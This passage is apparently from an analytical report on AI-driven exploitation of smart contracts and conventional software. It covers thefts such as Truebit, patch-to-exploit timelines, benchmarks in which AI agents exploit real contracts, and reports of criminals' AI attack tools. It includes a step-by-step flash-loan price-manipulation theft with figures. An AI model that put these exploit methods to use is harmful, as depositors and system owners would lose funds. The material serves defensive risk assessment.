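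SKANF produced working exploits for 394 of the bots. The $10.6 million potential loss in the paper's abstract is the total if each theft had happened when the bot's balance was highest. On June 5, 2025, the same exploits would have taken about $566,000. For 141 of them, the attacker would also have to control who starts the transaction, for instance by luring the bot's owner into sending it.

Much larger thefts followed. On January 8, 2026, an attacker took 8,535 ether from Truebit, a company that handles costly computations for other digital assets. The Record valued the ether at $26.44 million, and Chainalysis, a cryptocurrency-tracing firm, valued it at $26.2 million. The attacker exploited an integer overflow in the formula that priced Truebit's tokens. DL News explains that a number too large for the program to store wraps around to an unexpectedly small or negative one. If that number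 is a price, a huge order can cost almost nothing. According to Rekt's *Truebit*, the contract was about five years old, only its bytecode was public, and the attacker had put money in the wallet weeks before the theft.

Chainalysis counted $36.7 million stolen from contracts without published source between December 2025 and June 2026. A Chainalysis chart in BeInCrypto's *AI Pipelines Give Attackers Structural Advantage Over Crypto Defenders, Chainalysis Says* attributes the total to four exploits, and the losses at Truebit ($26.2 million), Trusted Volumes ($5.9 million), Aperture Finance ($3.2 million) and Ekubo ($1.4 million) add up to that amount. Crowdfund Insider's *AI Is Accelerating Discovery of DeFi and Smart Contract Attack Vectors* instead mentions five protocols. The fifth may be Sparkle, which the wallet that attacked Truebit had attacked 12 days earlier, according to Blockchain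 News.

Truebit accounts for 71% of the $36.7 million, so the total can't establish a trend. We also can't tell from it whether withholding source makes a contract safer. Digital Money Box's *Crypto Hackers Drain Over $36M From Protocols Using Unverified Contracts* compares the $36.7 million with more than $1 billion in thefts over the same six months, a share of less than 4%. A fair comparison would need the losses from contract flaws alone, and the amount of money held in contracts with and without published source, so the share may not be as low as it looks for a group that includes 15% of the most active contracts.

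The evidence that AI played a part in these thefts is indirect. Chainalysis argues that work that once took a skilled engineer days on a single contract can now be partly automated across a whole blockchain. Cantina's *The Truebit Exploit Explained* makes a similar case, and some developers told DL News that hackers were using AI to find targets. If one wallet attacked both Sparkle and Truebit, its owner may have been scanning systematically. But SKANF scans thousands of contracts without AI, and integer overflow is one of the best-known flaws in the field. The first of the 104 attacks on trading bots was in July 2021, before language models could have done the work. Xiao and colleagues' agents took $4.6 million in simulation, which is evidence that models can carry out such attacks but doesn't show that these thieves used them. Stronger evidence would be a thief's seized computer or an AI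 company's records of the thief's account.

Withholding the source code did not stop the thieves, and it hinders people who would have reported the flaws. BeInCrypto points out that well-meaning researchers can't read these contracts, and that several of the protocols that lost money had excluded the contracts from their bounty programmes. In Gervais and Zhou's simple break-even calculation, an outside defender who is offered no bounty never recovers the cost of a scan, however large the flaw. If reading bytecode doubled that cost from $3 to $6, the attacker's break-even value would rise only from $6,000 to $12,000.

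Obfuscation can also mislead the owner's tools. Yang and colleagues describe the theft of 22 ether, then worth $51,056, from an obfuscated contract with a well-known type of flaw. Mythril, an existing checking tool, detected part of the problem but rated it a low risk because the obfuscation hid the rest. Decompilers, which turn bytecode back into something like source code, don't always give usable results, according to *Reverse Engineering a Contract*, a tutorial in Ethereum's documentation. Someone then has to work through the instructions by hand, which a thief will do for $26 million but an unpaid volunteer probably won't.

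Makers of closed device firmware are in much the same position as Truebit. Attackers can buy the device and extract the program, while independent researchers may lack the time or legal permission to do so. Giving trusted reviewers the source code and paying them for what they find would remove much of this imbalance without making the code public.

### Closed software in banks

The International Monetary Fund says in *Financial Stability Risks Mount as Artificial Intelligence Fuels Cyberattacks* (2026) that closed software specific to the financial industry is harder to target than open-source infrastructure, but that this advantage is likely to erode quickly as AI capabilities spread.

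A longer IMF note gives reasons to expect that. In *Artificial Intelligence and Cybersecurity in the Financial Sector*, Adrian, Gaidosch and colleagues (2026) write that advanced AI can exploit flaws in old or specialised programs written in languages that few human attackers know. Banks run a lot of software like that. The note also describes Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, which found thousands of serious zero-days across every major operating system and browser. These include Windows, so the model evidently had some success with closed software. However, the two flaws the note describes in detail were in open-source programs, OpenBSD and the video software FFmpeg, so they are not evidence that the model can reverse engineer a large compiled program.

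The IMF's category covers two kinds of programs. Some are closed programs that a vendor sells to hundreds of banks or builds into payment terminals that anyone can buy second-hand. As models get better at reading compiled code, these programs lose the protection of closed source, and their owners should plan to patch them about as fast as open-source software. Other programs run only inside one clearing house. Even with a better model, an attacker would first have to get into the network or obtain a copy of the program from an insider or a supplier.

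That barrier is weakening as well. Adrian and colleagues report that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network without human help, a result that the UK's AI Security Institute confirmed. A bank can still make its source code, manuals and test systems harder to reach by keeping them away from the machines its staff use for email and the web. Knowing who could obtain a copy of a critical system is more useful than knowing whether its licence is open or closed.

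### From stolen tokens to usable money

Ethereum adds a new block of transactions every 12 seconds, so an attacker who exploits a contract can have the stolen tokens in less than a minute. The account that receives them is pseudonymous and requires no name to open, but anyone can see where the tokens go next.

The largest crypto theft in history shows how much can go wrong after attackers take the tokens. The thieves stole from an exchange, Binance, rather than exploiting a contract, but they faced the same problem of turning tokens into money. Chainalysis' *The $6.4 Billion Binance Exploit* (2026) attributes the theft, which began on October 29, 2026, to TraderTraitor, a North Korean group. Billions of dollars of the stolen funds were in stablecoins, tokens designed to keep the value of a dollar, and the companies that issue them can block any account. The thieves moved $500 million of stablecoins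 into a wallet for swapping. In nearly 20 minutes they exchanged $325 million of it for $285 million in ether, which no issuer can freeze, and so gave up 12% of the value for speed.

The freezes began less than an hour after the theft started. Weeks and Kharif (2026), in *Behind Binance Hack, a Reckoning Over Who Controls Crypto*, report that Tether froze more than $1.5 billion of its coin and Circle $1.1 billion, together about 40% of the stolen funds. In Gervais and Zhou's calculation, an attacker who expected to lose 40% of every theft would need a contract worth $10,000 to break even, instead of $6,000. Freezing on this scale would protect some small contracts but make little difference to one that holds millions.

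Most contract thieves can expect to lose less to freezes than the Binance attacker did. The Truebit attacker, for example, took ether, which has no issuer that can freeze it. Tether and Circle also froze the stolen Binance funds unusually quickly, at the request of the exchange and the US government. Until recently, Circle's policy was to wait for a court order, by which time the money could be gone.

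Victims don't automatically get frozen money back. The US Justice Department has begun legal proceedings to seize more than $1 billion of the stolen Circle coins (Casiano, *US moves to recover over $1B in crypto*, 2026). By December 2, Binance had recovered $28 million (The Korea Daily, *Binance hack recovery*, 2026), less than half a percent of the total.

Laundering takes much longer than the theft. Global Ledger's *Laundering Race 2025* found that it took about eight days on average in the first half of 2025 and 10.6 days in the second. The report also found that in about 76% of that year's hacks, the money had moved before anyone reported the theft publicly, so those hoping to stop the money have to detect the theft from the transactions themselves.

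Crypto may be a worse place than a bank to keep stolen money. Binance's research arm estimates that authorities and companies seized or froze about 11% of illicit crypto in 2025, about 55 times the rate for traditional assets, which would be about 0.2%. Binance has an interest in this conclusion, and Digital Today's *Binance says 2025 illicit crypto recovery rate 11 percent* notes that the calculation is still disputed. If the estimate is even roughly right, the contract thief's advantage is getting the money quickly, and a conventional criminal who gets money out has a better chance of keeping it.

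### Ransoms, stolen data and payment fraud

Ransomware attackers lock a victim's files, often after copying them, and demand money to unlock them or keep them private. The ransom depends on what the disruption would cost the victim, not on any balance in the system. A hospital's scheduling server holds no money, but avoiding a week without it could be worth a large payment to the hospital. The attacker has to wait for the hospital to decide and may get nothing. If the hospital pays in cryptocurrency, the attacker then has to launder it, as someone who stole from a smart contract would.

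Conventional defenders can reduce the attacker's revenue after a break-in because the victim chooses whether to pay. A company that can restore its systems from backups within a day has much less reason to do so. The owner of an emptied contract has no equivalent option. DeFi returns are therefore too high an estimate of what an exploit would earn from a well-prepared organisation, though they may be too low for one that can't tolerate an hour's interruption.

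Stolen data differs even more from a contract's balance, because its value depends on finding a buyer or on the victim's fear of publication. The thief may not know that value until someone makes an offer. The thief can sell the same records several times, but each sale puts another copy in circulation and lowers the price of the next. Better AI could find more databases to steal without increasing the number of buyers.

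Payment fraud comes closest to DeFi because the target holds money. The thief needs accounts to receive it, often in the names of recruits who take a share and may give evidence if the police find them. If a thief controls 20 accounts and the bank stops unusual transfers above $5,000, the first round of transfers can't bring in more than $100,000, however good the exploit is. To raise that limit, the thief needs more accounts rather than a second flaw. A payment company can therefore judge its own risk better by tracking the supply of fraudulent accounts alongside DeFi thefts. If thefts from contracts rise while fraudulent accounts remain scarce, attackers have better tools but no easier way to cash out through the company.

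### Selling an exploit

An attacker can avoid all these steps by selling the exploit to someone else. Pesoli and colleagues cite the prices that the broker Crowdfense offered in 2024:

| Target | Price offered |
|---|---|
| iPhone | $5–7 million |
| Android | Up to $5 million |
| WhatsApp or iMessage | $3–5 million |
| Safari | Up to $3.5 million |
| Chrome | Up to $3 million |

These prices are for exclusive, working exploits, not crash reports. The seller doesn't have to find a victim, negotiate a ransom or launder stolen money. If AI made it possible to build a Chrome exploit at a cost of $500,000, including failed attempts, selling it could be very profitable even if no theft were ever recorded. Selling exploits this way could make conventional software profitable to attack as early as DeFi, or earlier.

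A flood of new exploits would affect the markets for contract and browser exploits differently. The value of a contract exploit depends on the money in that contract, and a thief loses nothing if someone else empties a different one. A browser exploit is valuable partly because it is scarce. Pesoli and colleagues note that prices rise as vendors harden their products and can fall when one kind of exploit is oversupplied. If AI produced many Chrome exploits, sellers would earn less from each one, even if every exploit worked as well as before.

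A fall in broker prices could therefore be a better warning for browser and phone makers than a rise in DeFi thefts. The warning would be most convincing if prices fell while the products were, by other measures, becoming harder to attack. The 2024 prices can serve as a baseline because they predate the strongest models. However, they are advertised offers rather than records of sales, and prices could also fall because governments had cut their budgets.

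Buyers also have a reason to keep an exploit secret, because a spy who uses one sparingly may preserve it for the next operation. Pesoli and colleagues cite research by the think tank RAND that found zero-days can survive for years. A contract thief gains nothing by waiting, since depositors may withdraw their money or another thief may take it first. DeFi thefts appear on a public ledger within seconds, while phone attacks that take the same level of skill may stay hidden for years. Even if thefts from contracts rose before recorded attacks on phones, some or all of the delay might reflect how long the phone attacks took to become known.

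### Attackers who do not need a payout

A government that reads a rival minister's messages takes no money, and what it learns has no market price. The best available clue to its value is what governments pay for exploits. Several million dollars for one phone is far more than a thief could hope to steal from most phone owners. A saboteur who wants to stop a power station may also be willing to lose money on the attack. Cheaper scanning helps both kinds of attacker but may not determine whether they attack. They are more likely to be limited by a shortage of skilled staff, lack of access to the target and fear of retaliation.

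The operator of a power grid therefore can't use a break-even value from DeFi to predict when an attack will come. Even if automated theft from contracts were unprofitable, a hostile state could still have good reason to attack the grid. A rise in contract thefts would be only slightly more informative, because it would suggest that capable tools were in circulation but would not be evidence of a state's intentions.

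The indicator covers at least one state, North Korea, which steals cryptocurrency to raise money. Hackers with ties to its government took about $2 billion in 2025, according to Chainalysis figures in The Record. Expected revenue matters to them much as it does to a criminal gang, although they have little to fear from the police at home. Chainalysis reports that TraderTraitor has attacked exchanges and individual investors as well as DeFi, so it can move to whatever pays best. The Binance theft brought in about 170 times as much as the four thefts from contracts without published source. A month with few DeFi thefts may therefore mean only that the most capable thieves were attacking other targets.

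For systems that spies or saboteurs might target, tests of what current models can do against similar software are a better guide than any estimate of profit. Adrian and colleagues recommend technical controls that limit how far an intruder can move and how much damage a breach can do. Separating a power station's control system from its office network makes espionage, sabotage and extortion harder, even if the operator doesn't know which the intruder intends.

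## How fixed code and linked contracts change repair and damage

Because nobody can edit a smart contract's code after release, a flaw that a conventional vendor would patch may never be fixed. Links between contracts also let damage spread between services within seconds. Some conventional systems are almost as hard to repair, but few are so closely linked.

### Code that its owner cannot change

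Suppose the developer of the savings pool finds the faulty balance function before any attacker does. Correcting the line takes a minute, but the contract at that address will keep running the old code. If the developer released the contract without a way to repair it, the main option left is to ask depositors to withdraw, but attackers can learn where to look from a public warning. The developer could also attack the pool first and return the money, as the anonymous hacker did with the reward calculator's token.

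*Upgrading smart contracts*, a page of Ethereum's documentation, describes several ways to prepare for repairs. In a migration, the developer releases a corrected contract, copies the users' balances into it and persuades everyone to switch, including the developers of other contracts that call the old one. Copying takes time and requires fees. The old contract still works, so anyone who leaves money there remains at risk.

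A proxy lets developers repair a flaw without moving users to a new contract. Users deal with a fixed contract, the proxy, which holds the money and the records but runs code from a second contract. To repair a flaw, the developer releases a new second contract and changes the address stored in the proxy. The fix applies to every user from the next transaction. Another design keeps the main rules fixed and makes only helper contracts replaceable, so it can't repair a flaw in the main rules. Most Ethereum contracts have no upgrade mechanism, but the minority that have one hold a lot of money.

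Anyone who can replace a contract's code can also steal from it by pointing the proxy to code that pays out all its funds. Projects therefore often require several people to approve a change, and some add a timelock, a compulsory delay before the change takes effect. The delay gives users who distrust the change time to withdraw their funds, but it also holds up urgent repairs. The replacement code is usually on the public blockchain during the delay, so an attacker can compare it with the old code and exploit the flaw before the repair takes effect.

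A pause function, written into the contract before release, reduces that danger by letting an authorised account stop withdrawals or other actions immediately. The team can pause the contract, wait out the timelock and reopen with the new code. Honest users can't get their money during the pause either, and anyone who steals that account's key can shut down the service.

### Repair times in conventional systems

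Who installs a fix can matter more than how fast the vendor writes it. On March 4, 2026, the security firm Wiz reported a serious flaw in GitHub, where developers store and share code. According to Help Net Security's *88% of self-hosted GitHub servers exposed to RCE, researchers warn (CVE-2026-3854)* (2026), GitHub fixed its own website in under two hours. Some organisations run GitHub's software on their own servers, and 88% of those servers were still vulnerable nearly eight weeks after the report.

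Browsers update themselves, but fixes still take time to reach users. *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits* (Xiao, Abbott and colleagues, 2026) reports that, for 18 Firefox security fixes, the median time between a fix appearing in the public source code and the release of a version containing it was 19 days. Users then had to restart the browser. Mozilla has since moved Firefox's small updates from monthly to roughly weekly. In companies that use Windows Autopatch, Microsoft's update service, a patch typically takes seven days to reach 90% of devices, and a forced restart follows on day 11.

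The same study lists medical devices and industrial control systems among the systems that are slow or difficult to patch. Often only the manufacturer can change the firmware, and the owner can install updates only at fixed times. A hospital has to take an infusion pump out of use to update it. If a chemical plant shuts down for maintenance once a year, and a fix for one of its controllers comes out a month after the shutdown, the flaw stays unpatched for another eleven months.

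| System | Who installs the fix | Time to repair | Most similar contract |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web service | The operator, once for all users | Under two hours for GitHub.com | One with a proxy and no timelock |
| Browser | The vendor sends it and the user restarts | A median of 19 days from public fix to release for Firefox, plus the restart | One with a proxy and a timelock |
| Hospital device | The hospital or manufacturer, once new firmware exists | Until the device is free | One that needs a migration, or cannot change if support has ended |
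| Industrial controller | The plant's operator | Until the next planned shutdown | The same as for a hospital device |

Old software on an ordinary server can also be nearly impossible to repair. In October 2026 attackers began exploiting PHP2Shell, a pair of flaws in the programming language PHP that let an outsider run code on a web server without logging in. OffSeq's *PHP2Shell in the wild* (2026) lists every version from 5.4 (released in 2012) to 8.5.11 as affected. PHP's developers released fixed versions for branches 8.2 to 8.5, and source-code fixes exist for three older branches. The owner of a site on an even older branch has to move it to a newer one and risk breaking parts of the site. Many owners have put off this move, which is much like migrating a contract.

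The owner of an unsupported device can still restrict who reaches it. A hospital, for example, can disconnect an old scanner from the internet and keep scanning patients. An unchangeable contract with no pause function or access limits accepts calls from anyone. Thefts from old contracts are therefore a reasonable warning for old devices that are still exposed to the internet, but they exaggerate the danger to isolated devices.

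### When a patch gives away the flaw

A patch protects everyone who installs it but puts everyone else in more danger, because attackers can work backwards from it to find the flaw. This mattered less when turning a patch into an exploit took an expert weeks. Xiao, Abbott and colleagues note that the WannaCry worm of 2017 struck 59 days after Microsoft patched the flaw it used.

Given the same 18 Firefox fixes, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview wrote its first working exploit in just under an hour and had eight in about 12 hours. For 21 flaws in the Windows kernel, where no source code was available, it produced eight exploits for a total of $15,700, or about $2,000 each. These were not complete attacks, because the Firefox exploits worked against the browser's JavaScript engine running on its own, and the Windows exploits require an attacker who can already run programs on the machine. Still,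 if 10% of a company's 10,000 computers have no patch after a week, a $2,000 exploit costs $2 per vulnerable computer.

Having the patch seems to help attackers. In *CyberBinGym*, Wijayadi, Xiao and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents compiled programs from before and after a fix, with no source code or description of the flaw. The best agent, OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.6, triggered the flaw in 88 of 100 cases and exploited it in 20. On a subset of 20 cases, it succeeded in five with the patched program and in two without it, a difference too small to measure how much the patch helps. Standard protections that developers can turn on when compiling a program had a larger effect. With these on, the agent could exploit only two of the 20 programs it had exploited before. Vendors who ship products with such protections may therefore give customers who are slow to install patches more time.

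Criminals already use patches to develop attacks. On August 27, 2026, the maker of PaperCut, a program for managing office printers, issued emergency patches. SC Media's *PaperCut MF/NG flaws attacked with hundreds of AI agents* reports that attackers were already exploiting the flaws. GreyNoise's *AI Orchestrated Campaign Against PaperCut NG/MF* describes an attacker who downloaded the old and new versions four days after the patches came out and, with AI, broke into a first victim in under four hours. By September 2 the attacker had compromised at least 440 servers at 395 organisations, including 11 organisations in 26 seconds. Only 12 victims lost control of their whole network. Good internal defences may have protected some of the others, but the attacker also hadn't followed up every break-in. An organisation that installed the patch in the first four days would have kept this attacker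 out.

In November 2026 Google described a more general tool, exploit_agent, that it had found on a criminal's server. *Google issues warning on 'era of autonomous attacks'* (Matthews, 2026) reports that the tool was designed to study new updates and attack computers that had not installed them. The server also held data stolen from victims, but Google didn't disclose how many attacks had succeeded.

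Fast patching does not help if the attack comes first. Arghire (2026), in *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches*, reports that the first known attempts came four days before the fix and that mass attacks began shortly after it. Schneier (2026), in *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline*, quotes a developer whose own AI agents found an unpatched flaw from a rough idea of what it involved. Open-source projects often discuss a fix privately before releasing it, and this evidence suggests that even a hint from those discussions could be enough for an attacker to find the flaw.

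IT Brief New Zealand reports figures from the Zero Day Clock, a project that measures the time from a flaw's public disclosure to the first detected attack. The average fell from almost two months in 2024 to 21.5 days in 2025 and minus eight hours by July 2026, which means that the first detected attack now came before disclosure on average. This doesn't show that most patches arrive too late, because a few flaws that attackers used secretly for months could pull the average below zero, and the measure leaves out flaws that nobody attacked.

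Changing one address repairs a contract with a proxy for all its users at once. DeFi thefts therefore reveal little about the risk to conventional machines that remain unpatched for weeks after a release. A vendor can learn more about that risk by comparing how long current models take to turn its patches into exploits with how long its customers take to install them. If the exploit takes four hours and the rollout takes a week, the vendor should make updates automatic wherever it can and tell other customers how to protect the system until they install the update.

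### How a loan and a false price become a theft

Composability means that contracts can use one another as parts, so a single transaction can borrow from one service, trade on a second and deposit in a third. This makes flash loans possible, which the borrower must repay within the same transaction. If the borrower can't repay, the whole transaction fails and the loan is reversed. The lender therefore needs no collateral and can lend millions of dollars to a stranger.

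Suppose an exchange contract holds 1 million units of a minor token and $1 million in stablecoins. It follows a common pricing rule that keeps the two amounts, multiplied together, constant, and the token's price is $1. A separate lending contract accepts the token as security, values it at the exchange's current price, and lends up to 75% of that value. Leaving out fees, an attacker can do the following in one transaction:

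1. Take a flash loan of $1 million.
2. Spend it all on tokens. The exchange now holds $2 million, so its rule leaves it with 500,000 tokens, and the attacker gets the other 500,000. The price rises to $4.
3. Deposit those tokens with the lending contract, which values them at $2 million, and borrow $1.5 million.
4. Repay the flash loan and keep $500,000.

The attacker never repays the $1.5 million. If the lending service immediately sold the abandoned tokens back to the exchange, it would get $1 million, leaving its depositors $500,000 short. Doubling the flash loan would raise the theft to $2.5 million, provided the lending contract had $4.5 million available. The attacker needs almost no money to begin with, even for a large attack.

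The exchange and the lending contract both followed their rules. The mistake was to let the lending rule depend on a price that a single customer could change. If the lending contract had used the price from before the transaction, it would have valued the tokens at $500,000 and lent only $375,000, and the attack would have failed. Using older prices is also risky, because in a real crash the contract would lend too much against a token that had already lost its value.

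Conventional services can also combine badly. A phone company may let a caller move a number to a new SIM card, and a bank may send login codes to that number. Each practice is convenient on its own, but a thief who deceives the phone company can then receive the bank's codes. The thief still has to succeed at two companies in turn, may leave traces at the first before reaching the second, and can't borrow a million dollars for a few seconds without collateral. The speed and size of flash-loan thefts therefore don't carry over to most conventional software. Testing services together is useful in both settings, because checking each one separately would miss flaws that arise from the combination.

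### Copied flaws and shared suppliers

The PHP2Shell flaws spread differently because they were in PHP itself. *PHP2Shell* (Tsai, 2026) quotes an estimate that PHP underpins 70% of websites. WordPress, Drupal and Joomla all run on PHP, so a site built with any of them could be vulnerable without a mistake in its own code. This is a risk of the software supply chain, the components and suppliers that a product relies on. Copied code also spreads flaws in DeFi, where the Balancer theft of November 2025 hit other services that had reused Balancer's code.

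When a flaw has been copied, a defender with a complete list of components knows where to look, and the same fix works everywhere. A list doesn't reveal a flaw that exists only in the way services are combined, like the one in the lending example. To find that kind of flaw, someone has to test the services together or check how each one behaves when it receives false information. Fixing it may also require two organisations to agree on which of them should change.

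How quickly a defender can repair a copied flaw depends on how the code reaches users:

- **A separate dependency**, such as PHP on a web server, is something the server's owner can update without waiting for the maker of each website program, as long as the programs work with the new version.
- **Code built into products** takes longer. If ten manufacturers have put the same faulty library in their routers, each must release new firmware, and a manufacturer that has gone out of business never will.
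- **A shared supplier** runs the code in one place for many customers, so one repair protects them all, as at GitHub.com. But one successful attack or outage can also affect them all.

Moving to a shared supplier can therefore replace a slow repair with a simultaneous failure. Suppose ten banks each have a 1% chance of losing their payment system in a given week. If the failures are independent, the chance that all ten fail in the same week is almost zero. If the banks rely on the same supplier and fail only when it does, the chance is 1%. Each bank fails equally often on average in both cases, so no bank can see the difference in its own record, but a regulator who knows which suppliers the banks use can.

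One reason the IMF gives for treating AI-enabled attacks as a threat to financial stability is that a model that finds a flaw in widely used software may expose many institutions at once. Adrian and colleagues likewise name shared digital infrastructure and common service providers as sources of systemic risk. Total DeFi losses are a poor measure of that risk. A more useful measure would be the time between the first theft from a flawed contract and the thefts from its copies. If that time shrank from weeks to minutes, makers of products with shared code would have reason to expect attacks to spread faster from one product to the rest.

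### Limits on the damage

Some attacks will succeed before any repair, so defenders also need ways to make them less harmful.

| Limit | When it helps | When it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Reversing a payment | The money is still in an account that a bank can reach | The thief has withdrawn it or bought cryptocurrency |
| Fraud checks | A payment looks unusual before it leaves | The thief imitates the customer's normal payments |
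| Backups | An attacker has destroyed or locked data | The attacker has copied secrets, or reached the backups too |
| Manual operation | Staff can do the essential work without the computer | The work is too fast or too large to do by hand |
| Pausing a contract | The team learns of the flaw before a theft, or the theft takes several transactions | One transaction takes everything |
| Capping withdrawals | An attacker tries to take a large sum at once | The theft is smaller than the cap, or nobody responds |

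Ethereum has reversed a theft, but only in extraordinary circumstances. In 2016, after a thief took about 3.6 million ether from the investment fund The DAO, most of the network adopted a software change that moved the money to a contract from which investors could reclaim it. Others refused, and the ledger split in two. Victims of an ordinary theft can't expect thousands of computer operators to change their software for them.

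Caps and pauses work best together. Suppose the 500-ether savings pool limits withdrawals by all users combined to 25 ether in any 60 minutes. If the team notices the theft and pauses the pool within two hours, the thief gets at most 50 ether. A pause alone would come too late, because the first transaction would take all 500 ether, while a cap alone would still let the thief empty the pool in less than a day. The cap has to apply to the whole pool because anyone can open another account for free. It therefore also inconveniences honest depositors, who would need most of a day to withdraw their money if they all wanted to leave.

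A cap on borrowing would limit the flash-loan attack in the same way. If the lending contract could lend only $200,000 an hour, the attacker could still sell the spare tokens back to the exchange and repay the flash loan, but the lending service couldn't lose more than $200,000 in the first hour. The team would have that hour to find out why someone had suddenly borrowed the full amount.

A company network has no single balance to cap, so its owner has to rely on barriers between machines. The IMF calls such controls costly and complex, but among the most effective tools for containing AI-enabled attacks. They matter most when a system's owner can't repair it quickly. According to GreyNoise, at least one PaperCut server survived because a web firewall blocked the attack. Such a firewall can protect an old server for months while its owner plans a replacement, but an attacker who gets around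 it can still exploit the original flaw.

Restoring a backup or reversing a payment does not help a patient who has received the wrong dose. Nurses can set a drip by hand if a pump stops, but they may not notice a pump running at the wrong rate. A mechanical limit on the rate would protect the patient even if an attacker controlled the pump's software and nobody noticed.

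## Experiments with AI attackers on contracts and conventional software

Since early 2025, researchers have had AI agents attack copies of real smart contracts and conventional programs. They have tested several models on both, so the results can help show whether AI could exploit contracts before it could exploit conventional software. The contract tests also give dollar totals, which may reflect the agents' skill or just how much money a few contracts held.

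### SCONE-bench and its dollar scores

Xiao, Killian and colleagues built SCONE-bench, a benchmark of 405 contracts that attackers exploited between 2020 and 2025 on Ethereum and two compatible blockchains. The cases come from DeFiHackLabs, a public collection of past attacks rewritten as runnable code.

For each case, the agent works on a fork, a private copy of the blockchain as it stood at a chosen block. It receives the contract's source code and balances, tools for testing code and finding the best way to sell tokens, and a million units of the blockchain's currency, so it usually doesn't need a flash loan. It has 60 minutes to find a flaw and write a script that exploits it. The attempt succeeds if the agent ends with at least 0.1 ether (or 0.1 BNB, the currency of Binance Smart Chain) more than it started with. The researchers convert the gain into dollars at the exchange rate on the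 day of the real theft, and each model's score is the best of eight attempts.

Ten models together exploited 207 of the 405 contracts, for $550.1 million in simulated thefts. Some of these successes may reflect memorization, because descriptions of most of the attacks were public before the models were trained. The 34 cases that happened after the models' knowledge cutoffs, the dates their training data end, are more informative. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5 exploited 19 of these for $4.6 million. That total adds up the largest amount any model took from each contract, and no single model took all of it. Opus 4.5 had a later cutoff than the others, so only 20 cases were new to it. It exploited 13 of them for $3.7 million.

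Two of the 19 contracts accounted for 92% of the $4.6 million. The other 17 yielded about $370,000, an average of $22,000 each. Opus 4.5 took $3.5 million, almost its whole total, from one case, FPC. GPT-5 exploited the same case but took only $1.12 million, because it did not attack all the other contracts with the same flaw. Xiao and colleagues give this as a reason to score in dollars, since the two models would score the same on this case if only success were counted.

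### A scan that barely paid for itself

SCONE-bench can't measure profit because it includes only contracts already known to be vulnerable. To estimate profit, Xiao and colleagues ran a search on October 3, 2025 without preselecting vulnerable contracts. They started with the 9.4 million contracts deployed on Binance Smart Chain in the previous six months and kept only tokens with published source code, recent trading and at least $1,000 of liquidity on exchanges, which left 2,849.

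Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 each analysed every contract once and found the same two zero-days. One was the faulty reward calculator. The other was in a token-launching service that collects trading fees and shares them with a beneficiary named by each token's creator. If the creator had named nobody, any caller could claim to be the beneficiary and withdraw the fees. Four days after the agents found this flaw, a real attacker used it to take about $1,000.

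GPT-5's results were:

- cost: 2,849 runs at an average of $1.22, or $3,476
- revenue: two exploits worth $3,694 together
- profit: $218, or $109 per exploit

The profit is 6% of the cost, which includes only the model's fees. Gervais and Zhou's allowance of $3 per contract for infrastructure would add $8,547 to the cost and turn the profit into a large loss. Missing the calculator flaw, which brought in about $2,500, would also have led to a large loss. But at the peak of trading in June, that flaw alone could have brought in more than five times the cost of the scan.

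Two vulnerable contracts in 2,849 is an incidence rate of 0.07%, close to the 0.1% that Gervais and Zhou assumed. With only two vulnerable contracts found, the true rate for flaws of this kind could plausibly be from 1 in 12,000 to 1 in 400. The rate also applies only to small, recently launched tokens, not to the large lending and trading services that hold most of the money in DeFi.

Xiao and colleagues expect such scans to become much cheaper. Over four generations of Claude models, the median amount of text a model had to process to produce a working exploit fell by 70%. That figure covers only successful attacks, however, and nearly all of the scan's cost went on contracts where the agents found nothing. A cheap first check that ruled out half the contracts would save an attacker about $1,700 on this scan, even without better models.

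### Three different doubling times

In May 2026, Cheng and colleagues tested Anthropic's newer models on 12 contracts exploited after January 1, 2026, the latest knowledge cutoff of any model in the test. Claude Mythos Preview exploited all 12 and took $35 million. The next-best model took about $20 million.

One of the 12 was Truebit, from which the real thief took about $26 million. Only Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7 exploited it. If Mythos Preview took as much as the thief did, about three-quarters of its score came from this contract.

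Cheng and colleagues calculate that exploit revenue has doubled every 0.7 months since Opus 4.5. For earlier models, they give a doubling time of 1.1 months and attribute it to the original study by Xiao and colleagues, which reports 1.3 months. Neither post explains the difference. Projecting the trend forward magnifies this small difference. Over a year, revenue would rise about 600-fold if it doubled every 1.3 months, 1,900-fold at 1.1 months and 140,000-fold at 0.7 months. Xiao and colleagues also report that revenue rose from $5,000 to $4.6 million in one year, which works out to a doubling every 1.2 months.

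These rates depend heavily on a few contracts. Without the two largest cases, the later total in the first study would be about $370,000, and the doubling time would lengthen from 1.2 to 1.9 months if none of the original $5,000 came from those two. Over the same year, the share of cases exploited rose 28-fold, from 2% to 56%, while revenue rose 920-fold.

The fastest rate can't have lasted long either. Starting from $35 million in April 2026, when Anthropic gave its partners Mythos Preview, revenue that doubled every 0.7 months would pass $84 billion, all the money DeFi held in October, in about eight months. Revenue from the 12 contracts has little room to grow, because a better model could only take more money from contracts that Mythos Preview has already exploited. Researchers will need new contracts to continue the series, and the next total will depend partly on how much money those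 contracts held.

### How much help the agents had

Other tests of AI agents' skill with smart contracts have produced success rates from zero to over 70%. Much of the spread comes from what the researchers told the agents and whether the agents could have seen the answers before.

Gervais and Zhou tested A1 on 36 past attacks, running each of six models twice on every case. A1 exploited 26 of the cases with at least one model. It exploited 17 (63%) of the 27 cases from VERITE, a set that a non-AI search tool had already solved. OpenAI's o3-pro succeeded in 54% of its attempts, and Google's cheaper Gemini 2.5 Flash in 15%. A1 could run its code and see what went wrong, which made a large difference. o3-pro succeeded on its first try in 14% of attempts and by its second try in 38%.

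A1's success rates are weaker evidence of its ability to steal money than they seem. Five of the 26 exploits earned practically nothing. Against SafeMoon, a token whose code let anyone destroy other people's holdings, A1 made about $10,300, while the real attacker took $8.6 million. Only five of the 36 attacks happened after o3's knowledge cutoff, so training data describing the earlier attacks may also have helped.

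EVMbench, which OpenAI released in February 2026 with the crypto investor Paradigm and the security firm OtterSec, uses 120 flaws that reviewers found in audit contests. In its developers' tests, the best agent detected 45.6% of the flaws and exploited 72.2% of a selected subset of them. The developers concluded that finding a flaw was the main obstacle and exploiting it comparatively easy.

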